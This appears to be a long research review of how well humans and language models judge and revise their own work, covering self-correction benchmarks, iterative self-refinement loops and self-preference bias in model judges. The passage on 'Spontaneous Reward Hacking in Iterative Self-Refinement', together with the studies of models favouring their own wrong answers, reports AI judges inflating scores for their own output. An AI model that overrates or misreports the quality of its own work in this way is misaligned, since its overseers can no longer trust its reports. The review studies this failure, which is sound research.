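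A 2008 study by the psychologist Paul Silvia directly measured how well people choose among their own ideas, and its result was more encouraging than those from Amsterdam and Pennsylvania. Students gave answers to tasks such as finding unusual uses for a common object, then marked the answers they considered most creative. Their choices agreed with independent raters' scores more often than chance would predict, and people who were more open to new experience chose better. This result conflicts less with Rietzschel's than it may seem to, because Silvia asked students for their most creative answers and had raters score creativity. Nobody had to carry out the ideas, so feasibility had little chance to influence the choices. Rietzschel's students also did better than chance when they were told to choose by the same criterion the raters scored.

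It may help to wait before choosing. In an experiment by Ritter (2012), some participants wrote down ideas immediately, some after thinking about the problem, and some after doing a distracting task. The distracted participants were better at picking out their most creative idea. I would not put much weight on this because it is only one experiment.

Ideas are even harder to judge when they are still rough. In five experiments, people ranked their initial ideas and then developed them, and the idea they had ranked second tended to turn out best.

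### Experience and feedback from audiences

Most of these experiments used students who worked on a problem for less than an hour. A professional who has spent decades producing work and seeing how it is received might judge it much better. Beethoven is the strongest case for this. In a 2007 study, Aaron Kozbelt compared the composer's recorded remarks about his own works with their later reputation and found that the two broadly agreed. This counts against Simonton's view that creators are poor judges of their own work.

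But Beethoven, unlike a student with a list, was commenting on compositions rather than first ideas for them, often after musicians had performed them and audiences and critics had responded. Some of his accuracy may therefore have come from outside feedback. He is also only one composer, remembered because he succeeded, and a composer with worse judgement might not have left work that anyone wanted to study.

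Experience alone does not reliably lead to better work. In *Creative development as acquired expertise*, Simonton compared the success of 911 operas by 59 composers with seven measures of the composer's experience, including the years since their first lessons and the number of operas and other compositions they had completed so far. Success did not simply rise with experience, and the pattern suggested that composers could specialise too narrowly and could benefit from writing other kinds of music. Because the data cover the quality of the operas but not the composers' opinions of them, they only indirectly test whether expertise improves judgment.

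Feedback can also mislead creators. Berg found that circus creators were better than managers at judging other people's acts, but not if their own poor ideas had previously succeeded with audiences. An act can do well because of the venue, the music or the performer's fame, and its creator may then credit the idea. None of these studies gave some creators accurate feedback and withheld it from others over a long period, so they cannot show how much of an experienced creator's judgement comes from audience feedback and how much from practice.

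## Models revising their own answers to questions with a known solution

The students in Amsterdam and the raters who scored their ideas may have valued different qualities in an idea. Questions with a known solution avoid this problem, because researchers can use an answer key to count how often revision helps. Most research on whether language models can correct themselves has used such questions, and the early results were poor.

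### Revision without the answer key

By 2023, several papers had reported that models answered more accurately after criticising and rewriting their answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated some of this work in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used three prompts to have the model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again based on that review. The model went through up to two rounds of review.

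Some of the earlier studies used the answer key to decide when to stop. Once an answer was right, the model did not revise it again, so the harm rate was zero however badly the model judged its own work. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Random guessing would have done almost as well. Each question has five options, so trying two of the four remaining options at random would fix half of the wrong answers and bring the score to 87.9%.

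Huang and colleagues then removed the answer key, so the model had to choose whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, with key | Two rounds, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
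| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Some of the loss in accuracy came from the wording of the review prompt. Telling a model to find problems with its answer implies that there are some, and on CommonSenseQA the wrong options often look relevant enough that the model switches to one. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy after two rounds fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA. With 200 questions in each sample, each drop is one question. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% or lower on GSM8K with every wording they tried. None of these models gained from revision, but how much accuracy they lost depended on the model and the prompt.

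### How much recovery makes up for the harm

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, R the recovery rate and H the harm rate. Revision can only recover answers that were wrong, which are a share 1 − a of the total, and can only spoil answers that were right, which are a share a. Therefore

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × R − a × H.

Revision raises accuracy when R/H is greater than a/(1 − a), where R is the share of wrong answers it corrects, H is the share of right answers it spoils, and a is the share of first answers that are right. If half of the first answers are right, R only has to exceed H. If 90% are right, R has to be more than nine times H. GPT-4 first got 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right (95.5%), so R had to be more than 21 times H. After two rounds of revision it had 178 right, so it had spoiled at least 13 right answers, and there were only nine wrong ones to correct.

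In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured how one round of revision affected the accuracy of 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Two models had the same recovery rate, 35.0%, but revision raised accuracy for one and lowered it for the other.

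| Number of questions | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right, became wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, became right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 708 | 227 |

The smaller model had 230 of 1,319 answers right at first, or 17.4%, and spoiled 44 of them, a harm rate of 19.1%. The formula gives

0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191 ≈ 0.26,

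and the exact gain is 25.5 percentage points. The larger model started at 89.3% and spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, which gives

0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054 ≈ −0.01,

a loss of 1.1 points. It was much more careful with its right answers, but it had few wrong ones to recover. At its starting accuracy, the smaller model's recovery and harm rates would have cost about 13 points.

Zhang also gave 11 models five revision instructions for the same first answers on BoolQ. Some urged the model to keep its answer, and others urged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Stronger urging to switch increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right.

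One remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a small classifier to decide, from features of the first answer, whether the model should revise it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% when the classifier chose which to revise. But the classifier relied on an outside signal, since it was trained on questions with known answers. It was also unreliable. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

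### Gains that a better first attempt would have given

Llama-3.1-8B's first score of 17.4% on GSM8K in Zhang's study is suspiciously low. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, got 76.9% on the same problems from the slightly older Llama-3 8B without any revision. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 43.0% even after its large gain. Something in Zhang's procedure, perhaps the prompt or the way the program extracted answers, probably lowered its first score.

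Huang and colleagues re-examined a result on CommonGen-Hard, where the task is to write a text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts. Self-Refine, a method that alternates feedback and rewriting, had raised the share of concepts covered from 44.0% to 67.0%. But the first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include every concept; only the feedback step did. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

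Revision also takes extra calls to the model. The simplest other way to use those calls is majority voting, where the model answers the question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared this with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise each other's answers. A single answer was right on 76.7% of GSM8K problems. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% and voting 88.2%. Debate had looked good in earlier work partly because researchers compared it with voting among only three answers.

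Voting works only when a program can tell whether two answers match, so it can't choose among essays or hypotheses. For these, a mediocre judge may still be the best option.

### Can a model recognise its own right answers?

Jiang and colleagues tested judging separately from rewriting. Each of 14 models answered each question several times, then saw its own answers together and chose the best. The researchers compared the accuracy of the chosen answers with that of answers picked at random. The difference is the generation-verification gap for a judge that keeps one candidate. The questions tested mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions.

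The models chose significantly better than chance in only two cases, both on general knowledge. Llama-2 70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5 from 67.1% to 69.2%. The smallest Llama-2 did far worse than chance on the same test, falling from 37.1% to 20.2%.

These results don't rule out a small gap. Jiang and colleagues used "no gain" as their null hypothesis, and a small gain is hard to confirm with about a thousand questions. Their strongest models improved slightly on almost every test, GPT-4-Turbo by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The judges also had little variety to choose from, because the sampling settings favoured answers to which the model assigned high probability. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with implausible ones, such as the correct answer to a different question, the models chose the correct answer much more often. The models could reject implausible answers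 but had trouble rejecting the wrong answers they were likely to generate, as one would expect from shared error.

A model may fail to find a mistake even when it can repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, with the first faulty step, if any, marked. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake, or correctly found none, in only 52.9% of cases. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, accuracy rose on all five kinds of task, and the model spoiled few answers that were already right. Having models check each step at greater length also made them more likely to find fault with sound solutions.

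Missing knowledge can't explain every failure to self-correct. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes an experiment by Tsui on 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the text appeared to come from elsewhere. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. The models evidently had the knowledge needed to fix these errors, so presenting a model's draft as someone else's work might help it self-correct without any outside feedback.

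Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to check their own work more readily. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible contradiction or failed check from those in which the model expresses doubt about a step without any such sign of error. Reasoning models consistently made the second kind of correction, while ordinary models almost never did. The count includes only solutions that reached the right answer, so it can't show how often such doubts led a model to replace a correct step with a wrong one.

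### Answers that are easy to check

By 2026, newer models were benefiting from much the same procedure that had failed in 2023. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models a second pass at puzzles, exam questions and word games. The models' average accuracy or score rose on every benchmark.

The gains were largest on Boolean satisfiability. The model gets a formula made of many short clauses and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such an assignment can take a long search, but checking one only requires reading through the clauses. Revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. On average, it removed about two-thirds of the errors.

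In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of all questions on which a wrong answer became right, and the second is the percentage on which a right answer became wrong. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning puzzles, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions, all multiple-choice here. "Gemini Pro" is Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE and Gemini 3 Pro elsewhere.

| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
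|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On satisfiability problems, the models changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones, as one would expect if they were really checking. DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved on HLE even though they overturned most of their right answers, so they weren't recognising which answers were right. DeepSeek had only 13.5% of its first answers right, and revision made 63% of those wrong (a loss of 8.5 percentage points). Claude Haiku 4.5's harm rate was 77%. Both models gained because so many of their first answers were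 wrong, and a fresh guess at each question might have done nearly as well.

The BBEH results have a weakness that Huang and colleagues would recognise. The first prompt asked for only a short answer or a letter, while the revision prompt let the model think step by step. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer thinking, which the model could have done the first time. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with majority voting.

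To test whether ease of checking explains the gains, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 kinds of BBEH puzzle on how easy their answers are to check and how much reasoning they need. A puzzle's average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with its ease of checking and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning it needs. Movie recommendations, rated as hard to check and needing little reasoning, lost 4.3 points. But logic-grid puzzles gained the most, 16.2 points, although the models rated them harder to check than most of the others. The models also rated them as needing the most reasoning, so the extra room to think may have mattered more there than the checking.

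The test closest to an open-ended task was a version of the game Codenames. The model sees six words and gives a one-word clue that should lead a guesser to three of them and away from the rest. Many clues are acceptable, and there is no reference answer. Four of the five models scored higher after reconsidering their clues. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue 98.7% of the time, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. At that rate, a model isn't choosing between its first clue and its second, although Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and still improved. The guesser was the same model as the clue-giver, so the gains may partly reflect associations that a human player wouldn't share.

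### Checks that run the code

*Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a loop that it describes as needing no external feedback. In each round, the model writes solutions to a problem, selects the best so far and notes what to avoid next time. For each of 203 hard programming problems, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote two programs per round for eight rounds. Its accuracy on hidden tests rose from 63.5% to 73.9%, and that of a related model, o3, rose from 57.1% to 71.9%.

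To select a program, however, the model writes test cases with inputs and expected outputs, and a computer runs the candidates on them. Running a program shows what it does, which the model might get wrong by reading the code. The test results are therefore an outside signal, and they account for most of the improvement. Without running tests, o4-mini reached 66.5%, so the notes and new strategies contributed 3.0 points and the tests contributed 7.4. For o3, the contributions were 4.5 and 10.3 points, respectively.

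Tests that a model writes can still reflect its own misunderstandings. One problem asked for the cheapest way to turn one string of zeros and ones into another by flipping digits. For four rounds, o4-mini's programs passed most of its own tests but failed the hidden ones, because the model had overlooked that temporarily flipping already-matching digits can save money. It found the right approach in the fifth round.

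Zhuang and colleagues tested the loop on competition mathematics without running code. A majority vote over its 64 rounds solved all 30 problems with each of two models, while a plain vote among 64 independent attempts solved 29 with one model and 28 with the other. Each model also missed one problem in one of three repeated runs, so these results give little evidence that the notes add much to voting.

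### Rating answers singly or in pairs

Stronger evidence that a model can select among its own answers without running anything comes from Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*. They compared two ways of judging. In the first, the model rated each of its solutions alone from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated one won. In the second, it saw two solutions side by side and rated both. The final score of solution i was a weighted share of its wins,

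score of i = Σ w v / Σ w,

summed over its opponents, where v is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The weight w is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum, so clear wins count for more than narrow ones. After every solution had met a few opponents, the procedure paired solutions with similar scores, as in a Swiss chess tournament.

Comparing solutions in pairs worked better than rating them one at a time. With 16 solutions to each problem in CodeContests, a set of programming problems, pairwise judging raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's final choice from 66.1% to 73.3%, and that of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 39.4% to 46.1%. Pairwise judging used more model calls in these tests, but it was also more accurate when each method had 64 calls in total for writing and judging. Qwen3-4B then averaged about 45% on programming tests with pairwise judging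 and 33% with single ratings.

Single ratings often failed because too many solutions got top marks. On one problem, the model gave 10 out of 10 to 12 of its 16 solutions, though only 4 were correct, and it chose one that was too slow for large inputs. The difference between a slow method and a fast one was easier to see when the model compared solutions side by side. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiment, scores that bunched near the top did little harm because they preserved the ranking, but here the 12 solutions were tied, so their scores couldn't rank them.

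The equal-compute comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from judging solutions in pairs. When solutions were rated singly, Singh and colleagues used the extra calls to generate more solutions. They could instead have rated each solution several times and averaged the ratings, which would also have reduced noise and broken ties.

Jiang and colleagues found little difference between rating answers separately and choosing among them together. They used older models and mostly easier questions, and their candidate answers were often alike. Singh and colleagues found the largest gains on hard problems. A typical solution by GPT-OSS-20B to these problems was right 40.2% of the time, while the solution it chose by pairwise comparison was right 63.9% of the time. On easy problems, 99.3% of solutions were already right, so choosing among them could improve accuracy very little.

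In another test of the method, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight possible fixes for each of 300 real bug reports from Python projects. It then judged the fixes from the report and the proposed changes alone, without running the code or seeing the rest of the project. Taking the first fix solved 79 of the 300 bugs, rating the fixes individually solved 85, and comparing them in pairs solved 100.

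## Models rewriting their own text over many rounds

A translation or an essay can be slightly better or worse in many ways, unlike a bug fix, which either passes the project's tests or fails them. A model can keep revising such text indefinitely, so studies of this kind of revision compare the model's own score for each version with a score from a source outside the model.

In 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, the best-known loop of this kind. A single model writes a draft, gives specific feedback on it, and rewrites it to follow that feedback, using a separate prompt for each step. The last two steps repeat until the feedback contains nothing more to fix or the loop reaches a set number of rounds. Madaan and colleagues reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over a single attempt by models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and up to 13 points on code written by Codex.

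The tasks included writing dialogue replies, inventing acronyms, speeding up code and solving mathematics problems. Some had an automatic measure, such as how many required words a text contained. For matters of taste, people compared outputs without knowing which method had produced them, and GPT-4 also judged the outputs. Huang and colleagues traced the gain on texts with required words to an unclear first prompt.

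### Ten rounds of translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran a similar loop for ten rounds with six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three smaller open-weight models. They measured how far each model overrated its own work as

bias = (1/n) Σ (model's score for output i − outside score for output i).

The main task was to translate 100 sentences from each of four languages, including Yoruba, into English. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. The judge had no information that the translator lacked. Xu and colleagues got most of the outside scores from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation. A graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba examples from each of three models, with these average results.

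| Model | Human score, draft | Human score, round 10 | Own score, draft | Own score, round 10 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

(Gemini's average scores for its drafts imply a bias of 8.4, not the published 9.62.)

By the tenth round, all three models rated their translations as nearly perfect, while the human scores had hardly changed. With one rater and 50 examples, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed, but the BLEURT scores did not improve either.

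Part of the rise in bias comes from the loop's rule for keeping rewrites. The loop kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the model's score for the surviving text could not fall. As in best-of-N selection, this can raise the score without improving quality, so any imperfect judge would show some growth in bias. The flat human scores are more informative, because selection by a judge whose scores correlated even modestly with quality should have raised them, unless the rewrites were worse than the drafts on average.

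Selection also inflated the scores without any rewriting. Llama 2 7B's bias rose from 8.75 when it scored a single translation of each sentence to 20.9 when it generated 32 independent translations and kept the one it scored highest.

In one example, the Yoruba sentence quotes someone who has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's draft translation was "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", getting the age, the animal and the direction of the change wrong. The human rater and GPT-4 both gave it −11. The first rewrite called the rats healthy and changed "At this point" to "Currently". The human score fell to −12, while GPT-4's rose to −10. The second rewrite called the rats non-diabetic and changed "Currently" to "Presently". The human score returned to −11, but GPT-4 gave itself 0, a perfect score, with all three mistakes still in place.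 Under the loop's rule, no later rewrite could replace this one, because no score is higher than 0.

Although the translations did not become more accurate, they did become more fluent and easier to understand over the rounds, according to UniEval, a program trained to rate text.

Rewriting worked better when the task was to write a text containing about 30 given words, which is easier to check. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that used every word rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, then levelled off. An unclear first prompt can't explain this gain, because the prompt already asked for exact matches. The models' estimates of their own success still rose much faster than their actual success. This bias also grew on 100 mathematics problems.

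### Essays marked by people

The models may have known too little Yoruba to find their mistakes. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, chose a task better suited to language models, improving 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of the model gave feedback and marks from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, details, style and overall quality. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the two continued for five rounds. Pan and colleagues also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to mark the essays by the same rubric. Three people marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

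The marks GPT-3.5 gave its own rewrites rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. The human raters agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they found that depth, details and style stopped improving after one round or got worse. GPT-4 also overrated its rewrites, but by less, and the human marks for its later versions were rising. Pan and colleagues call this reward hacking, although the term usually refers to training and the models' parameters did not change here.

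Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 mark each essay without the earlier conversation, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. The same model had written the essays, so self-judging alone does not explain the inflated marks. The shared conversation seems to matter. When the author and the judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's marks diverged from the human marks, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one was given three rounds and the other one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge are prone to the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but that doesn't explain why the fresh copy's marks were so much closer to the human ones.

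A shared conversation can't be the only cause of inflated scores, though. In the translation loop, the model saw only the latest version or feedback at each step, and its bias still grew. That loop used the model's own scores to decide which rewrites to keep, whereas the essay loop kept every rewrite. Scores can apparently rise more than quality does either because the judge has seen the whole revision process or because the loop selects for high scores. Using a fresh copy of the model as judge addresses only the first cause.

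### Why models favour their own text

One proposed cause of self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that three models could distinguish their own text from other text with better than 50% accuracy. When additional training was used to vary this ability, models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

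A more recent result fits this explanation poorly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, first without names and then with each answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. If recognition were the main cause, the labels should have increased self-preference, but they reduced it slightly, by 0.094 places in a ranking of eight. This does not rule recognition out, because the models might already have recognised their answers without the labels, or they might have corrected for a bias that the labels made obvious.

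Another proposed cause is a preference for text that the model finds probable. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. A model usually assigns high probability to its own text, so this preference would lead it to favor that text even without recognizing it as its own.

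Xu and colleagues found something similar when they gave models translations by a different system. GPT-4 and Gemini initially scored these translations too harshly. After paraphrasing them in their own style, the models scored them more generously relative to BLEURT, even though their BLEURT scores were lower than before. A preference for probable text would be especially harmful in a search for new ideas, because unusual hypotheses tend to need improbable sentences and the judge might give them lower scores as a result, though neither study tested this.

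### Bias or deserved preference?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate this from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Among pairs with exactly one right answer, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time.

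This number is less reassuring than it seems, because a model that is right in 97 of 100 such cases can reach 97% by always choosing its own answer. A better test is how often the model chose its own answer when it was wrong and the other model was right. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answer.

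Even these cases don't prove that authorship matters, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to judge anyone else's solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. For each question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, they found another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. They then calculated

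excess self-preference = P(judge prefers its own worse answer) − P(judge prefers the other model's worse answer).

On factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance and other models' 42.7%, so it still showed some real bias. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. Earlier work had used summarisation to link self-preference to self-recognition, but on that task GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged their own inferior summaries more harshly than other models' inferior summaries.

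The control removed about 99% of the apparent bias in mathematics, but 79% in following open-ended instructions and 68% in truthfulness. The remaining bias was therefore larger on some of the tasks where quality is harder to check. The estimates for those tasks are also less certain, because other models judged which answer was better.

Whether a judge is biased or merely incompetent matters less in a generate-and-judge loop than in ranking models against each other, because the loop keeps the bad answer either way. If the problem is mostly incompetence, replacing the judge with another model of similar ability won't help much unless that model makes different mistakes.

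### Self-preference in newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Ansari and colleagues tested eight recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Every model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers. For each answer, the measure of bias was

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

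All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, or about half a standard deviation of the ranks from 1 to 8. The bias appeared with and without a rubric. In simulated consultations with patients, it was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Because the outside judges were also models, the study shows that each model's answers match its own tastes more closely than they match other models' tastes. Only doctors' ratings could show whose ranking was more accurate.

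*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models in several languages, does use human labels. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model's responses than people do, then subtracts the excess found for six unrelated judges. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6, and GPT-5 favoured those of GPT-4o-mini by 5.3.

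On tasks that a program can check, the results vary more. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often judges wrongly marked failed requirements as met. For programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. The ratio is this high partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model, the latter not significantly different from 1. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the use of software tools, found almost no overall self-preference in GPT-5.4, except on sequence accuracy, where it overrated its own work by 17 points and each other model's by at most 1.

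Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own output.

We can therefore no longer assume that every model shows self-preference on every task. Self-preference has nearly disappeared on some checkable tasks, but it remains substantial in Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings. The studies use different tasks and measures, so they can't establish a trend. They also measure single verdicts, so they don't directly show what would happen if these models rewrote text over ten rounds.

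### When every candidate is the model's own

In many loops the model chooses only among its own outputs, and overrating them all equally doesn't change its choice. This may explain why two findings on pairwise comparison seem to conflict. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they scored them separately, yet Singh and colleagues found that comparing pairs helped models choose among their own programs. In the second study, both outputs came from the same model, so the judge couldn't favor its own output over another model's.

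A model that overrates all its outputs equally can still end a loop too soon. GPT-3.5 gave its first Yoruba translations an average score of −2.6, while the human rater gave them −22.2, so the model's scores suggested there was little left to fix. Such a model can also replace good text by someone else with worse text of its own. Unlike uniform overrating, a preference for probable text biases comparisons among a model's own outputs, because some are more predictable than others. A loop with such a judge would tend to keep the most predictable ones.

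### Larger models, different judges and outside feedback

The evidence on larger models is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that the bias of Llama 2 70B stopped growing after about five rounds of translation, while that of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing. But Chen and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to defend their own wrong answers, and this pattern remained after Roytburg and colleagues applied their control. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the problem in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they asked models to reason step by step, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on instruction-following.

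To reduce self-preference, the judge should be a model from a different family. The results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 support this, as does *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that judge descriptions of images and found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. Pombal and colleagues also tried a majority vote among judges from five families. The vote reduced self-preference but did not remove it, and it was at least as accurate as the individual judges. The benefit came mainly from including good judges, and less from the variety of families.

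In Chen and colleagues' study, models that answered questions better also tended to judge answers better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. An independent judge may therefore make more mistakes than the strongest available model would make when judging its own answers. Whether it is worthwhile to use a weaker judge from another company depends on how many mistakes the two models share.

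Accurate outside feedback helped most in the translation experiments. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own feedback with that of InstructScore, a program that compares a translation with a reference and reports each error's location, type and severity, but doesn't supply corrections. All three models they tried improved over five rounds, as measured by BLEURT. With this feedback, GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice in two rewrites, and the human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. GPT-4 could evidently produce the right translation but had not found its own errors. However, a program like InstructScore needs a reference translation, and there is no such reference for a new hypothesis.

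Smaller models may be unable to use even a correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solutions to mathematics and logic problems, along with the right answers. The models wrote themselves hints that did not give the answers away, then tried the problems again with only the hints. Accuracy rose by just 4.4 percentage points on average, and gains were smaller when hints were longer. Many hints were too general or contained logical inconsistencies.

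## Models combining random concepts and keeping what they rate interesting

The loops so far have started from a question or draft that somebody supplied. A loop could also run without a request, pairing things the model knows and keeping the connections it rates highly. Gwern Branwen proposed such a loop in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, with all their knowledge, had made no major discovery. Gwern answered that models, unlike people, stop learning once training ends, and that they do nothing between requests, whereas a person's brain keeps working in the background and occasionally produces a thought unrelated to the task at hand.

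AI systems have now produced major new results in mathematics, so Patel's question is out of date. These results weaken the claim that models lack something essential for discovery. They don't show whether Gwern's loop would work, because mathematicians had often already posed the problems, and the loop is meant to find connections nobody would know to ask for.

### The daydreaming loop

On each pass, a program draws two items at random from a database. It prompts the model, as a generator, to find a deep, non-obvious link between them, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a research question. It then prompts the model, as a critic, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The best ideas go into the database, where later passes can draw them. The critic's only new information is the finished idea, so the proposal relies on ideas being easier to judge than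 to produce, and Gwern gives the example that laughing at a pun is easier than making one.

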